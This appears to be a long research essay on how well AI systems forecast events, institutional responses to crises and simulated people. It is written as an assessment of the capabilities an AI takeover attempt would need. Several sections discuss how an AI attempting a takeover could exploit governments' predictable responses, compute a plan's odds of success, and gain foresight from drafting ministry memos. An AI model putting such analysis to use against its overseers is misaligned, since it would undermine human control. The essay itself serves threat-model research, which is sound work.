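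AI had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and 17 entries ranked above them by July on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only those questions. This is less surprising than the result on market questions, because language models are well suited to looking up records and working out how often something usually happens. The Institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill, since they often concern events without close precedent. Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

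Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the Institute's comparison in *Not So Fast*. It pointed out that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and that the superforecasters made them largely alone and with little updating, although randomised trials show that teams consistently beat individuals. Some market questions also look like dataset questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. The company has a commercial interest, but its objection about the baseline is sound. The Institute says that its comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable with time, and it has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

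Another problem is that entrants see the market's own price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, compared 527 entries with a forecaster who simply submits that price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did reliably better after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing so. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and on the 57 of their market questions with known outcomes they scored 0.083, against 0.100 for the market.

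On market questions, ForecastBench's own basic models did barely better than always answering 50% when they weren't shown the market price. When they were shown it, they did much better, but still worse than the price itself. Much of the skill that AI seems to show on these questions therefore comes from the people who set the prices. An AI that relies mostly on market prices is about as well informed as anyone else who can see them, so it has no lead over an opponent.

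Betting profits suggest that some systems can do more. According to the Hindustan Times, a developer at the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in the site's history. But the luckiest gamblers also rank high on past returns. FutureSearch, another forecasting company, gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio.

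### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hundreds of entrants compete in this seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, answering questions on topics like the price of oil and restrictions on data centres. Other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, working alone in Texas, built the winner. He says he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and it beat start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. But according to the Hindustan Times, the people who enter the cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

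Metaculus also compares its ten best bots with a team of ten Pros, people it selects for their records. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened, so zero means a tie. On yes-or-no questions, a bot score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the series:

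| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros' lead in the last two seasons could easily be due to chance. Individually, Pros still took the top four places and six of the top ten in the summer, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says the models are now close.

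A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of ten. Averaging in weak forecasters makes a team worse, so an AI wouldn't forecast better just by running more copies of a mediocre system.

### Research or judgement

A bot could forecast well because it finds better evidence or because it weighs the same evidence better. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues at FutureSearch, 2026) separated the two. The team built a set of 1,417 questions about events between October and December 2025, with around 10,000 saved web pages for each question. The models had finished training before October and could search only the saved pages, so the team could test them on past events without revealing the outcomes.

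In one condition, each model did its own research. In the other, all of them got the same written summaries and couldn't search. The table shows their Brier scores.

| Model | Own research | Same summaries for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

For comparison, the published figures imply that forecasting the average rate of "yes" outcomes for every question would score about 0.20. Opus was clearly best when it did its own research and lost its lead when it couldn't, while the other three barely changed. Its advantage therefore came mainly from what it found. Judgement still matters, though. A prompt with forecasting advice improved Gemini's score on the same summaries from 0.141 to 0.129, but it made no difference to Opus's score when Opus did its own research.

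The team then built a stronger forecaster, which averaged several runs, looked at related questions and corrected for past errors. On nearly the same questions it scored 0.119, against 0.130 for Opus. Its written reasoning included much more about how it might be wrong. The team warns that it may have fitted this forecaster too closely to these questions, but the result suggests that single models had not reached the limit of what was predictable.

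Nobody knows where the limit on forecasting these events is. Liptay and colleagues ran Opus eight times on each of 200 questions that an earlier model had found difficult. On 89 of them, all eight runs gave the wrong outcome a probability above 50%. The researchers can't tell whether the saved pages lacked the crucial fact, Opus misjudged, or something unlikely happened.

### A tournament on new ventures

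*AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026) describes a tournament in which Felipe Csaszar and two colleagues tested the strategy scholars' doubts about AI. They took 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and asked which would raise the most. All the projects had started after the models' training ended, and the team registered every prediction before the results came in.

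In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, each model compared every pair of 30 projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. Models and people read the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words. One human group consisted of 346 managers who made three comparisons each, and the researchers combined all of these into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without technology.

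The team measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order is exactly right and around 0 if it is no better than random.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

According to Smelser's account and the paper's introduction, the best investor ranked about 60% of pairs correctly, which is lower than in the paper's detailed results. Combining Gemini's ranking with the best investor's gave 0.67, worse than Gemini's ranking alone.

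With only 30 projects, the models' lead over the best investor just misses statistical significance (p = 0.063), while their lead over the managers is clear. The managers did much better at picking the top projects. The projects raised between $10 and almost $482,000, so an investor mainly needs to find the few big winners. The managers' top five picks raised 85% as much as the true top five, compared with 50% for the best investor and 19% for random picks. Several models did about as well as the managers. The models therefore had a large advantage in ranking all the projects, but little or no advantage in finding the few that mattered most.

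People were also at some disadvantage. A language model wrote the summaries, which left out the pictures, the comments and the money raised so far, and none of the people was a proven forecaster. The result is good evidence that AI can judge new ventures from a short text better than typical managers can. It is weaker evidence about how AI compares with superforecasters, or with investors who have met the founders.

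### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction so far

Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 prediction, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting, has held so far. The best bots have matched but not beaten the Metaculus Pros, who are close to the kind of team Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. The venture tournament doesn't count against the prediction, since it involved neither geopolitics nor trained forecasters.

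But the bots were far behind human forecasters when the prediction was made. It assumes that good human forecasters are already near the limit of accuracy. If they are, the bots' progress should slow sharply at about the human level. The bots gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and the following spring, then only one point by the summer. This fits a limit, but the scores are noisy and each season uses new questions, so two seasons with scores near zero can't establish one. A clear lead for the bots over the next few years would be strong evidence against the prediction.

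The Metaculus questions also cover sport, technology and business, so forecasts about geopolitics have to be scored separately. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents political forecasts by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies side by side, which should eventually make it possible to compare their accuracy on political events.

The prediction concerns accuracy, but AI forecasts are already far cheaper. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. At $5 each, $10,000 buys 2,000 forecasts. The coach company could get one for every town on its map, every week, where it could previously afford only one for the whole country. An AI with no better foresight than a good human team could still notice opportunities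 that the team never had time to consider. But its opponents could buy the same forecasts, so this is mainly an advantage over people who don't.

### Predicting events and predicting opponents

A bot in the Metaculus Cup doesn't change the price of oil by predicting it, but predicting what a rival will do might change what the rival does. Suppose the coach company forecasts that its rival will bid €8 million for the coach station, and so plans to bid €8.1 million. If the rival suspects this, it will bid more, and the forecast will be wrong because the company planned to act on it.

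An opponent can also deliberately make itself harder to predict. If it chooses between two moves by tossing a coin, q is 0.5 and nobody can average better than 0.25, however clever they are. Poker programs bluff for the same reason. Few organisations choose at random, and a company that has to order buses a year ahead can't hide all its plans. But a good record on events that don't react to the forecaster doesn't show how well it would do against someone trying to mislead it.

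There is some evidence that AI forecasters are weak at judging what leaders will do. For a study by Liptay and colleagues, experienced human forecasters reviewed 130 of Opus's worst forecasts and found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24. Many of these errors concerned whether leaders would do what they had said, or what they stood to gain. In October 2025, for example, a Nigerian lecturers' union was on a two-week warning strike, and its president said that in the next phase there would be "no going back". Opus gave a 72% chance of a new strike. It had read that the union would meet first to decide, but left this out of its final reasoning. A stronger forecaster treated the threat as bargaining and gave 30%. No new strike happened, so the two forecasts received Brier scores of 0.52 and 0.09, where lower is better.

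That threat was aimed at the Nigerian government, and Opus was only an observer. People resisting an AI could make threats and promises intended to influence it. The 24 errors were the worst of more than 1,400 forecasts, and the reviewers thought most of the others they saw were good, so the errors show a weakness rather than an inability. The team notes that its questions lean towards politics, which may make this kind of error look more important than it is.

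Forecasting tests also supply the questions, but a forecaster still has to work out what else to ask. Opus gave a 30% chance that Brazil's lower house would pass a long-delayed recycling bill before the end of 2025. It ran 17 searches on bill numbers and procedure but none on the UN climate summit Brazil was about to host, which gave the government a reason to hurry. The house passed the bill 12 days before the summit. In an open-ended setting, a strategist also has to think of the main question, as the coach company did with the football club's car park.

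Planners mostly need answers to conditional questions, such as what a rival will do if a company cuts its fares. These are hard to score because the company either cuts its fares or doesn't, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Liptay and colleagues want to add such questions to their next test and expect them to be significantly harder.

These forecasts also look only a short way ahead. The Kickstarter projects closed within weeks, the FutureSearch questions within eleven weeks and the Metaculus Cup questions within about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the British start-up Mantic, thinks that people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check. When the blogger Scott Alexander tried FutureSearch's system for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, it gave a 7% chance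 that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, a forecast that nobody can score for years.

Testing models on past events would be quicker than waiting for new ones, but their training data may include the outcomes. Liptay and colleagues had to leave out Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran into January 2026, because it seemed to draw on information from after the questions were written. A fair test of five-year forecasts would need a model trained only on text from before 2022, and the models of that time were far weaker. Training a strong new model only on old text is possible but would be expensive. Until someone does, the decline in accuracy that Tetlock saw at five years remains the best-known measurement for forecasts that far ahead, and it describes people working without AI.

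## Whether governments and institutions respond predictably to unprecedented crises

An AI attempting a takeover would gain more from forecasting how governments would react to it than from forecasting ordinary events such as elections. No government has faced such an attempt, so the closest evidence comes from other crises that caught governments unprepared.

### Three accounts of the Cuban missile crisis

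In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy, who put the odds of disaster between one in three and even, chose a naval blockade, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In work that became the book *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison gave three explanations of the blockade, each based on a different idea of what a government is.

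The first treats a government as a rational actor, like a single person who weighs options against goals. The Americans wanted the missiles gone without a nuclear war. Doing nothing would have left the missiles in place, and an invasion might have started the war. A blockade used the navy's superiority close to home and left Khrushchev to decide whether to escalate. A planner in Moscow who understood these goals could have ruled out the extreme options. But predicting whether the Americans would choose a blockade or a limited air strike would have been hard, because both made sense. Such explanations are also suspiciously easy to produce afterwards, since a historian can nearly always find some goal that an action served.

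In Allison's second account, a government is a collection of large organisations that mostly follow routines they have already prepared. Soviet crews built the missile sites in Cuba much as they built them at home, without camouflage, although the operation depended on secrecy. American officials decided on 4 October to send a spy plane over western Cuba, but it didn't fly until 14 October, partly because the CIA and the Air Force disputed whose pilot should go. When Kennedy's advisers wanted a small air strike, the Air Force planned a large one and still couldn't promise to destroy every missile. Someone who knew these procedures could have predicted the delay and the options that reached Kennedy, though not which option he would pick.

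The third account is about bargaining among officials, who differ in their jobs, reputations and influence. Most of Kennedy's advisers leaned towards an air strike at first. Then Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued for a blockade, and the president's brother Robert objected that a surprise attack would resemble Pearl Harbor. To predict this, a planner would have had to know who was in the room and who could persuade whom. Even nearly complete knowledge might not have been enough, because someone who knows how four members of a committee of five will vote can't predict the decision if those four are evenly split.

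Allison compared the three accounts to watching a chess game on a screen without seeing who moves the pieces. Most viewers would assume a single player with a plan. After several games, they might suspect that separate departments were each moving their own pieces by a fixed procedure, or that several players were arguing over every move, so that a rook might guard a corner one player cared about even though the team lost a knight.

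Suppose a coach company halves its fares and wants to predict how the regulator will respond. If the regulator is a rational actor, the company should ask whether low fares are good for passengers. If the regulator follows routine, the company can expect its usual six-week consultation. If officials bargain, the ruling may depend on a minister whose constituency includes a rival's depot. The first account helps predict roughly what the ruling will be and the second when it will come, but bargaining can make both predictions wrong.

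Allison's models have influential critics. In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the logic of all three and concluded that each needs substantial reformulation. The historian Barton Bernstein reviewed the 1999 edition of Allison's book in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*. He found that it did not explain the crisis and left some of the first edition's conceptual problems unsolved. Allison had offered his three accounts as a way to generate hypotheses, not to test them. They are useful as a list of things a planner would want to know, but they give no estimate of how often a planner who knew them would be right.

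### Preparedness rankings and COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic allows a rough test, because nearly every government faced the same new problem within a few months. If prepared routines determine how institutions respond, the best-prepared countries should have done best. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5, the United Kingdom second with 77.9 and Equatorial Guinea last with 16.2.

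Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, lists six analyses from March to October 2020 in which countries with higher preparedness scores had done worse, mostly with more deaths per person. He then followed 20 European countries for longer. In the table, a negative correlation means that countries with higher scores had fewer deaths.

| Date | Correlation between index score and COVID-19 deaths per person |
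|---|---|
| July 2020 | +0.52 |
| End of 2020 | none |
| July 2021 | −0.55 |
| End of 2021 | −0.71 |

Some countries did well early only because the virus had not yet hit them hard. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia had four of the five lowest death rates in July 2020, and a year later all four were among the five highest. Vietnam, with a score of 49.1, drew praise for its low case numbers until a surge began in April 2021. By September it had more than 13,000 new cases a day.

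Well-prepared countries also record a larger share of their deaths and tend to have older populations. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both in 183 countries. They divided each country's excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) in 2020 and 2021 by the number it would have had if its people had died at the United States' rate for their age.

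If the American excess death rates were 0.05% for people under 65 and 1.5% for older people, a country with 9 million people in the younger group and 1 million in the older one would have 4,500 + 15,000, or 19,500, expected deaths. If it had 39,000 excess deaths, its ratio would be 2, meaning twice as many as it would have had at American rates.

The correlation between the index and excess deaths was +0.11 before the correction for age, a result that chance could explain, and −0.39 afterwards. The negative correlation is in the expected direction, but index scores account for only about 15% of the variation between countries (0.39² ≈ 0.15). An outsider who relied on the scores would often have been badly wrong about a particular country. The United States, for example, had the top score but only the 41st-lowest ratio among 57 high-income countries.

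Even this modest result depends on the source of the death estimates. Ledesma and colleagues found the relationship using estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, but it disappeared when they switched to estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. According to the GHS Index website, some of the team worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps to produce the index. They did, however, report the unfavourable check in their abstract.

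Counting deaths is also a problem in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, which associates a 10% higher preparedness index score with about 3% more reported deaths 300 days into a country's outbreak, but about 10% fewer deaths after correcting for missing data and age. The first association was not statistically significant, and the second barely was. Comparing states within one country doesn't remove the difficulty. Boyce (2023), in *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes*, found that better-prepared American states reported more deaths in the first months of the pandemic, but that preparedness had little association with deaths later in 2020.

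The index may mostly measure which countries are rich and well governed. In Goldschmidt's European sample, national income per person predicted excess deaths as well as the index did (−0.71 against −0.69). Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 59 countries in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* and found that better-prepared countries had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Once they separated advanced economies from emerging ones, the link weakened and was not statistically significant in most years.

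The detailed scores in Ledesma and colleagues' analysis suggest the same. The ratio of deaths correlated at −0.60 with general government effectiveness, but only at −0.12 with whether the country had practised its response plans and −0.03 with its emergency response operations. The last two correlations are small enough to be chance. Practice may still help, since the index records whether exercises took place but little about their quality. Goldschmidt concludes that a preparedness score must also forecast what governments will and won't do, a task he calls "seemingly quixotic".

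### Copying the neighbours

Forecasting when governments would act turned out to be easier than forecasting how well they would do. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) tracked when 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, introduced five nationwide measures, including school closures and restrictions on movement, between 15 January and 30 March 2020. Four of the five measures reached almost 80% of the countries within two weeks in March, although they differed greatly in their hospitals, populations and numbers of infections.

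Sebhatu and colleagues then estimated what made a country more likely to act on a given day. Each earlier adoption of a measure in a region multiplied the adoption rate among the remaining countries there by 1.32 (95% interval 1.13 to 1.54). Three extra adoptions would therefore multiply the rate by about 2.3 (1.32³). A country's own death rate was a poor predictor of adoption.

Each additional point on a 100-point scale of democracy multiplied the adoption rate by 0.94, so a country ten points more democratic would adopt at roughly half the rate (0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54). But stronger democracies responded more to their neighbours. The published coefficients imply that one more adoption in the region would hardly change the rate in a country scoring 60, but would raise it by about half in a country scoring 90.

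Neighbouring countries might also act at similar times because the virus reaches them at similar times. Sebhatu and colleagues controlled for reported deaths and cases, but both undercounted the epidemic at that stage. *Diffusion by Leadership* (2025) offers a rival explanation, attributing a central role to the WHO, which countries looked to for guidance about when to act. Sebhatu and colleagues found that allowing for the WHO's pandemic announcement of 11 March didn't change their main results, though earlier guidance could have mattered.

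For an outside planner, the cause might not matter. Anyone who saw several neighbouring countries close their schools could have guessed that the next would do so soon. The official plans would have been less useful. According to IREF's *Policy emulation and government intervention*, an essay on a think tank's website, many of the measures that governments adopted were missing from their pandemic plans or appeared there only for very specific circumstances. Governments were predictable in those two weeks because they copied each other, which Allison's account of internal procedures would not have led a planner to expect.

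*Decision-Making in the Dark* (Curini, Daniele and Stanig, 2025) tracked Covid restrictions in OECD countries daily until March 2022. Governments tended to tighten restrictions after their neighbours did, but there was no visible effect when neighbours relaxed theirs. The IREF essay, written by one of the three, reports that a typical rise in the neighbours' strictness moved a country's own measures about twice as much as a typical rise in its own deaths. Governments also copied nearby countries whether or not those countries had contained the virus well.

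The essay attributes the asymmetry partly to domestic politics. Special committees and newly famous experts gained influence while restrictions lasted, and leaders who had defended strict measures didn't want to look inconsistent. This explanation is much closer to Allison's bargaining account. The essay also gives examples of neighbouring countries later choosing different policies, such as when Switzerland opened its ski resorts in the winter of 2020–21 while Italy kept its own closed.

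Curini and colleagues found that countries with weaker institutions copied other countries more, while Sebhatu and colleagues found that stronger democracies did. Democracy and institutional quality are different, and the first study covered only the opening weeks of the crisis. Still, a planner relying on these studies would get conflicting answers about which governments are most predictable.

### Russia's expectations in February 2022

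Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, unlike the school closures, was a contest between opponents, and Russia misjudged most of the other parties. Its leaders apparently expected the Ukrainian government to fall within days and Western countries to impose only limited sanctions, roughly as they had when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, President Volodymyr Zelensky stayed in Kyiv, and Russian forces had withdrawn from around the city by early April. Within days of the invasion, Western governments froze about half of the Russian central bank's reserves, and Germany dropped its policy of not sending weapons into war zones. In May, Finland and Sweden, which had stayed out of NATO throughout the Cold War, applied to join.

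Russia had many informants in Ukraine and centuries of shared history with it, so a lack of information seems unlikely to explain its misjudgments. Its forecast of the Western response was also understandable, because the same governments had responded mildly to Russian aggression eight years earlier, and forecasters normally start from such precedents. A planner who relies on institutions following their routines has to judge when an event is big enough to break those routines, and precedents are little help with that.

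Russian officials may have worsened their government's misjudgement of Ukraine by hesitating to bring Vladimir Putin bad news. But American officials, who had correctly predicted the invasion, also widely expected Kyiv to fall quickly. They understood Russia's plan and still misjudged how Ukraine would respond. One case can't show how often this happens, and historians tend to write more about invasions that went wrong in surprising ways.

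### What predictable defenders would mean for a takeover

The evidence partly supports the idea that routine makes institutions predictable at first, and that bargaining and public alarm make them harder to predict later. In the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, slow procedure came before the argument in the White House. In the pandemic, governments acted alike in March 2020 and diverged afterwards. Ukraine fits less well, because the biggest surprises came in the first week. Routine may instead determine how fast organisations notice an event and what options they have ready, while alarm and bargaining determine what leaders choose. Leaders can make that choice early if the shock is large enough.

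An attacker could exploit the predictable parts of a government's response by planning for a slow start and a limited set of prepared measures. Suppose a plan depends on four independent guesses about government responses, each with a 90% chance of being right. The chance that all four are right is 0.9⁴, or 66%. If two of the guesses had only a 50% chance of being right, the overall chance would fall to 0.9² × 0.5², or 20%. An AI that would attempt a takeover only at better than even odds would go ahead in the first case but not in the second.

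Defenders want to be predictable in some ways. Nuclear deterrence works only if each side is sure that the other could and would strike back. Governments would want an AI system, and anyone who might help it, to be certain that they would respond to a takeover attempt, but they would want the details to be hard to guess. Predictable responses also let allies rely on each other without long negotiations.

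The copying that Sebhatu and colleagues found could help either side. If one government reacted quickly to a dangerous AI system, most of its peers might follow within weeks, and if restrictions on AI lasted as pandemic restrictions did, each failed attempt would leave the attacker worse off. But if the first few governments hesitated, the others might too. Competition might also make governments less likely to copy each other's restrictions, because a country that refuses to restrict AI may gain on its rivals, whereas one that kept its schools open in March 2020 could expect mostly criticism.

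Bargaining is hard to predict partly because outsiders can't hear it. Soviet planners had no access to Kennedy's meetings, but an AI system that ministries used to draft memos and summarise discussions might have a good deal of information about who was persuading whom. That foresight would come from access, and Karnofsky expects people to hand over this sort of advantage voluntarily. It would be limited because officials change their minds. Kennedy began by favouring an air strike and settled on the blockade within a week, so even a full transcript of the first meeting would have led to the wrong prediction.

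## Rehearsing strategy on simulated people and institutions

A planner might be able to practise on an imitation of a finance ministry, though it can't practise on the real one as attackers practised on the Go program KataGo. A language model can answer questions as if it were a particular pensioner or official. If it did this accurately enough, a planner could try a move on a simulated public or government, see the response, and start again with another. This would partly replace the repeated games that self-play depends on.

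Researchers already run such simulations for other purposes. In *Generative Agents* (2023), a language model played 25 characters who lived in a virtual village for two game days. They passed on news, and the share of pairs who knew each other rose from 17% to 74%. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) simulates how adults with different skills judge Canada's AI strategy. It also lists other simulations, including ones of a basic income in a society of more than 10,000 agents, vaccine hesitancy and countries' diplomatic positions.

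### Building a practice opponent

Suppose the coach company wants to know what would happen if it halved its fares. It first writes personas, short descriptions of the people whose reactions matter, such as managers at rival firms, officials at the regulator, and several thousand passengers whose ages and incomes match the census. A language model then answers as each persona.

Next, the company sets the rules of interaction, such as who hears about the new fare, in what order the rivals and the regulator respond, and how much money a firm can lose before it closes. It simulates the same year several hundred times and looks at the spread of outcomes, because a model's answers vary. Then it changes the fare and repeats the simulations.

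Finally, the company has to compare the simulation with real people, for instance by checking whether simulated passengers respond to an earlier fare cut as real ones did. Without this step, it learns only the model's assumptions about passengers. Most evidence on accuracy comes from surveys and experiments, where researchers can obtain the real answers.

### Imitating individuals

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a standard questionnaire on attitudes and background. The team then gave a model one person's interview and survey answers, leaving out the answer it had to predict, and told it to respond as that person. They have since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5.

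| Source of the answer | Matches with the person's real answer |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Opus 5.5, knowing only demographic facts such as age and race | 60.4% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview and survey | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

People often report such results as a percentage of the participants' own consistency. The original version of the study became known for a score of 85% on that measure, and Opus 5.5 now gets 72.8/79.5, or 92%. These scores are high partly because giving everybody the most common answer already gets 59.3/79.5, or 75%. A more informative measure is how far Opus gets from the most common answer's score to the participants' own consistency, which is about two-thirds of the way.

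It did much worse at predicting how people behave towards each other. The participants played five games with real money, in which they made decisions such as whether to trust a stranger or contribute to a shared fund. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.29 when it had the interview and survey. Predicting the group's average choice for everyone would have given an error of 0.28, and when people repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The simulated players were too inclined to maximise their earnings, and training a model on other participants' choices did not fix this. This may be the more serious failure for a strategist, since bargaining with a rival is more like these games than an opinion survey.

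The same weakness appears in work on "digital twins", models meant to stand in for particular people. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on both the people and their twins. The twins' responses correlated only 0.20 on average with those of their humans, so a twin revealed little about whether its human was more willing than other people to share a certain article or apply for a certain job. On a measure of how close the responses were, random answers scored 0.629, personas built only from demographic facts scored 0.746, and the twins scored 0.748.

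The twins' average answer also missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying about ten people. Park and colleagues' latest results come from a much newer model, so better models may have narrowed the gap since then. But the tests also differed. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interviews, yet in those interviews participants had still stated their answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and given grounds for inferring their answers to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues' studies included material new to the participants.

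A planner would usually care more about simulating one minister than a thousand citizens. Ministers are unlikely to sit for an interview, but a simulation could draw on their speeches and votes. An AI system that drafted their memos would have much better material.

### Predicting crowds

Simulations do better at predicting how a whole population will respond to a message. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans and had GPT-4 simulate the participants' responses to each version of the material. The differences GPT-4 predicted between versions correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, matching or exceeding the accuracy of human forecasters.

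GPT-4 might have memorized some of the results, but according to the published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, the correlation stayed high for studies made public after its training data ended. The correlation was lower on a second collection of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to that of experts' combined forecasts.

The model was much worse at predicting the size of the effects. The economist Steve Bickley notes that its predictions were about twice as large as the real effects. The coach company could therefore use such a simulation to choose the best of three slogans, but not to decide whether an advertising campaign would pay for itself. If the campaign needs 5% more passengers to break even and the simulation predicts 8%, the real increase may be about 4%.

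The exaggeration varies between experiments, so halving every prediction would not correct it. In five other experiments, Park and colleagues found that simulated effects were typically 4.9 times too large when the simulations used interviews and surveys, and 8.2 times too large when they used only demographic facts. One of these experiments had almost no effect on real people but a clear effect on the demographic personas.

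Larger simulations don't fix this. *S²-MAS* (2026) offers a resource of 500 million personas. If a simulation has a systematic error b, its answers vary with standard deviation s, and it has n personas, its typical error is

√(b² + s²/n).

Adding personas reduces only the second term. If b is 0.35, as it is for the digital twins, and s is 1, the error is 0.47 with ten personas and 0.35 with 500 million.

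These simulations are starting to need less computing power, however. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that can run on a laptop. It gets the direction of differences between groups right in 84.3% of cases, slightly more often than Claude Opus 5 or Opus 5.5. On held-out questions from surveys it already knew, it put about 4.5% of answers in the wrong category, a modest improvement on the 5.6% that results from assuming every group answers like the country as a whole. The two Claude models were more accurate on entirely new questions.

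van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, consider simulated respondents unreliable as replacements for people and study how to combine the two. Suppose a simulation says that 60% of all passengers would switch to the coach company. The company asks 100 real passengers and finds that 46 would switch, where the simulation had predicted 58 of those same 100. It then lowers the overall estimate by 12 points, to 48%.

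The simulation's value depends on its correlation ρ with individual answers. In the best case, combining it with 100 real answers is as informative as having about 100/(1 − ρ²) real answers. With the digital twins' correlation of 0.20, that is 104 answers, which hardly justifies the effort. With the 0.64 that Park and colleagues reached on survey questions with graded answers, it is about 170. The method still needs answers from real people, which the coach company can easily get from its passengers, but an AI planning a takeover could hardly ask officials how they would respond to one.

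### Simulated crises

Model-run wargames come closer to the situations that matter for takeover. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), copies of one model led eight fictional countries for 14 turns. Each turn, they chose among 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. All five models tested escalated to some degree, most of them even when the game began without a conflict. In rare cases, models used nuclear weapons. No people played, so the experiment can't show whether people would have escalated less.

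*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared simulated players with human ones. In the study, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and OpenAI's models simulated teams facing the same crisis. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. The stronger GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine, so the more capable models did not imitate the experts more faithfully. A match means only that the study found no statistically significant difference, and a sample of thousands of teams would be more likely to detect one than a sample of 48.

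The simulated teams also discussed their options with what Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the teams did. In Allison's terms, the models left out the bargaining, which would hurt a planner because bargaining helped lead Kennedy to choose a blockade over an air strike.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

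At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The most accommodating option the models chose was returning to the starting position, which they did 6.9% of the time. A simulator like this would have had trouble producing the end of the Cuban missile crisis, in which Khrushchev withdrew his missiles.

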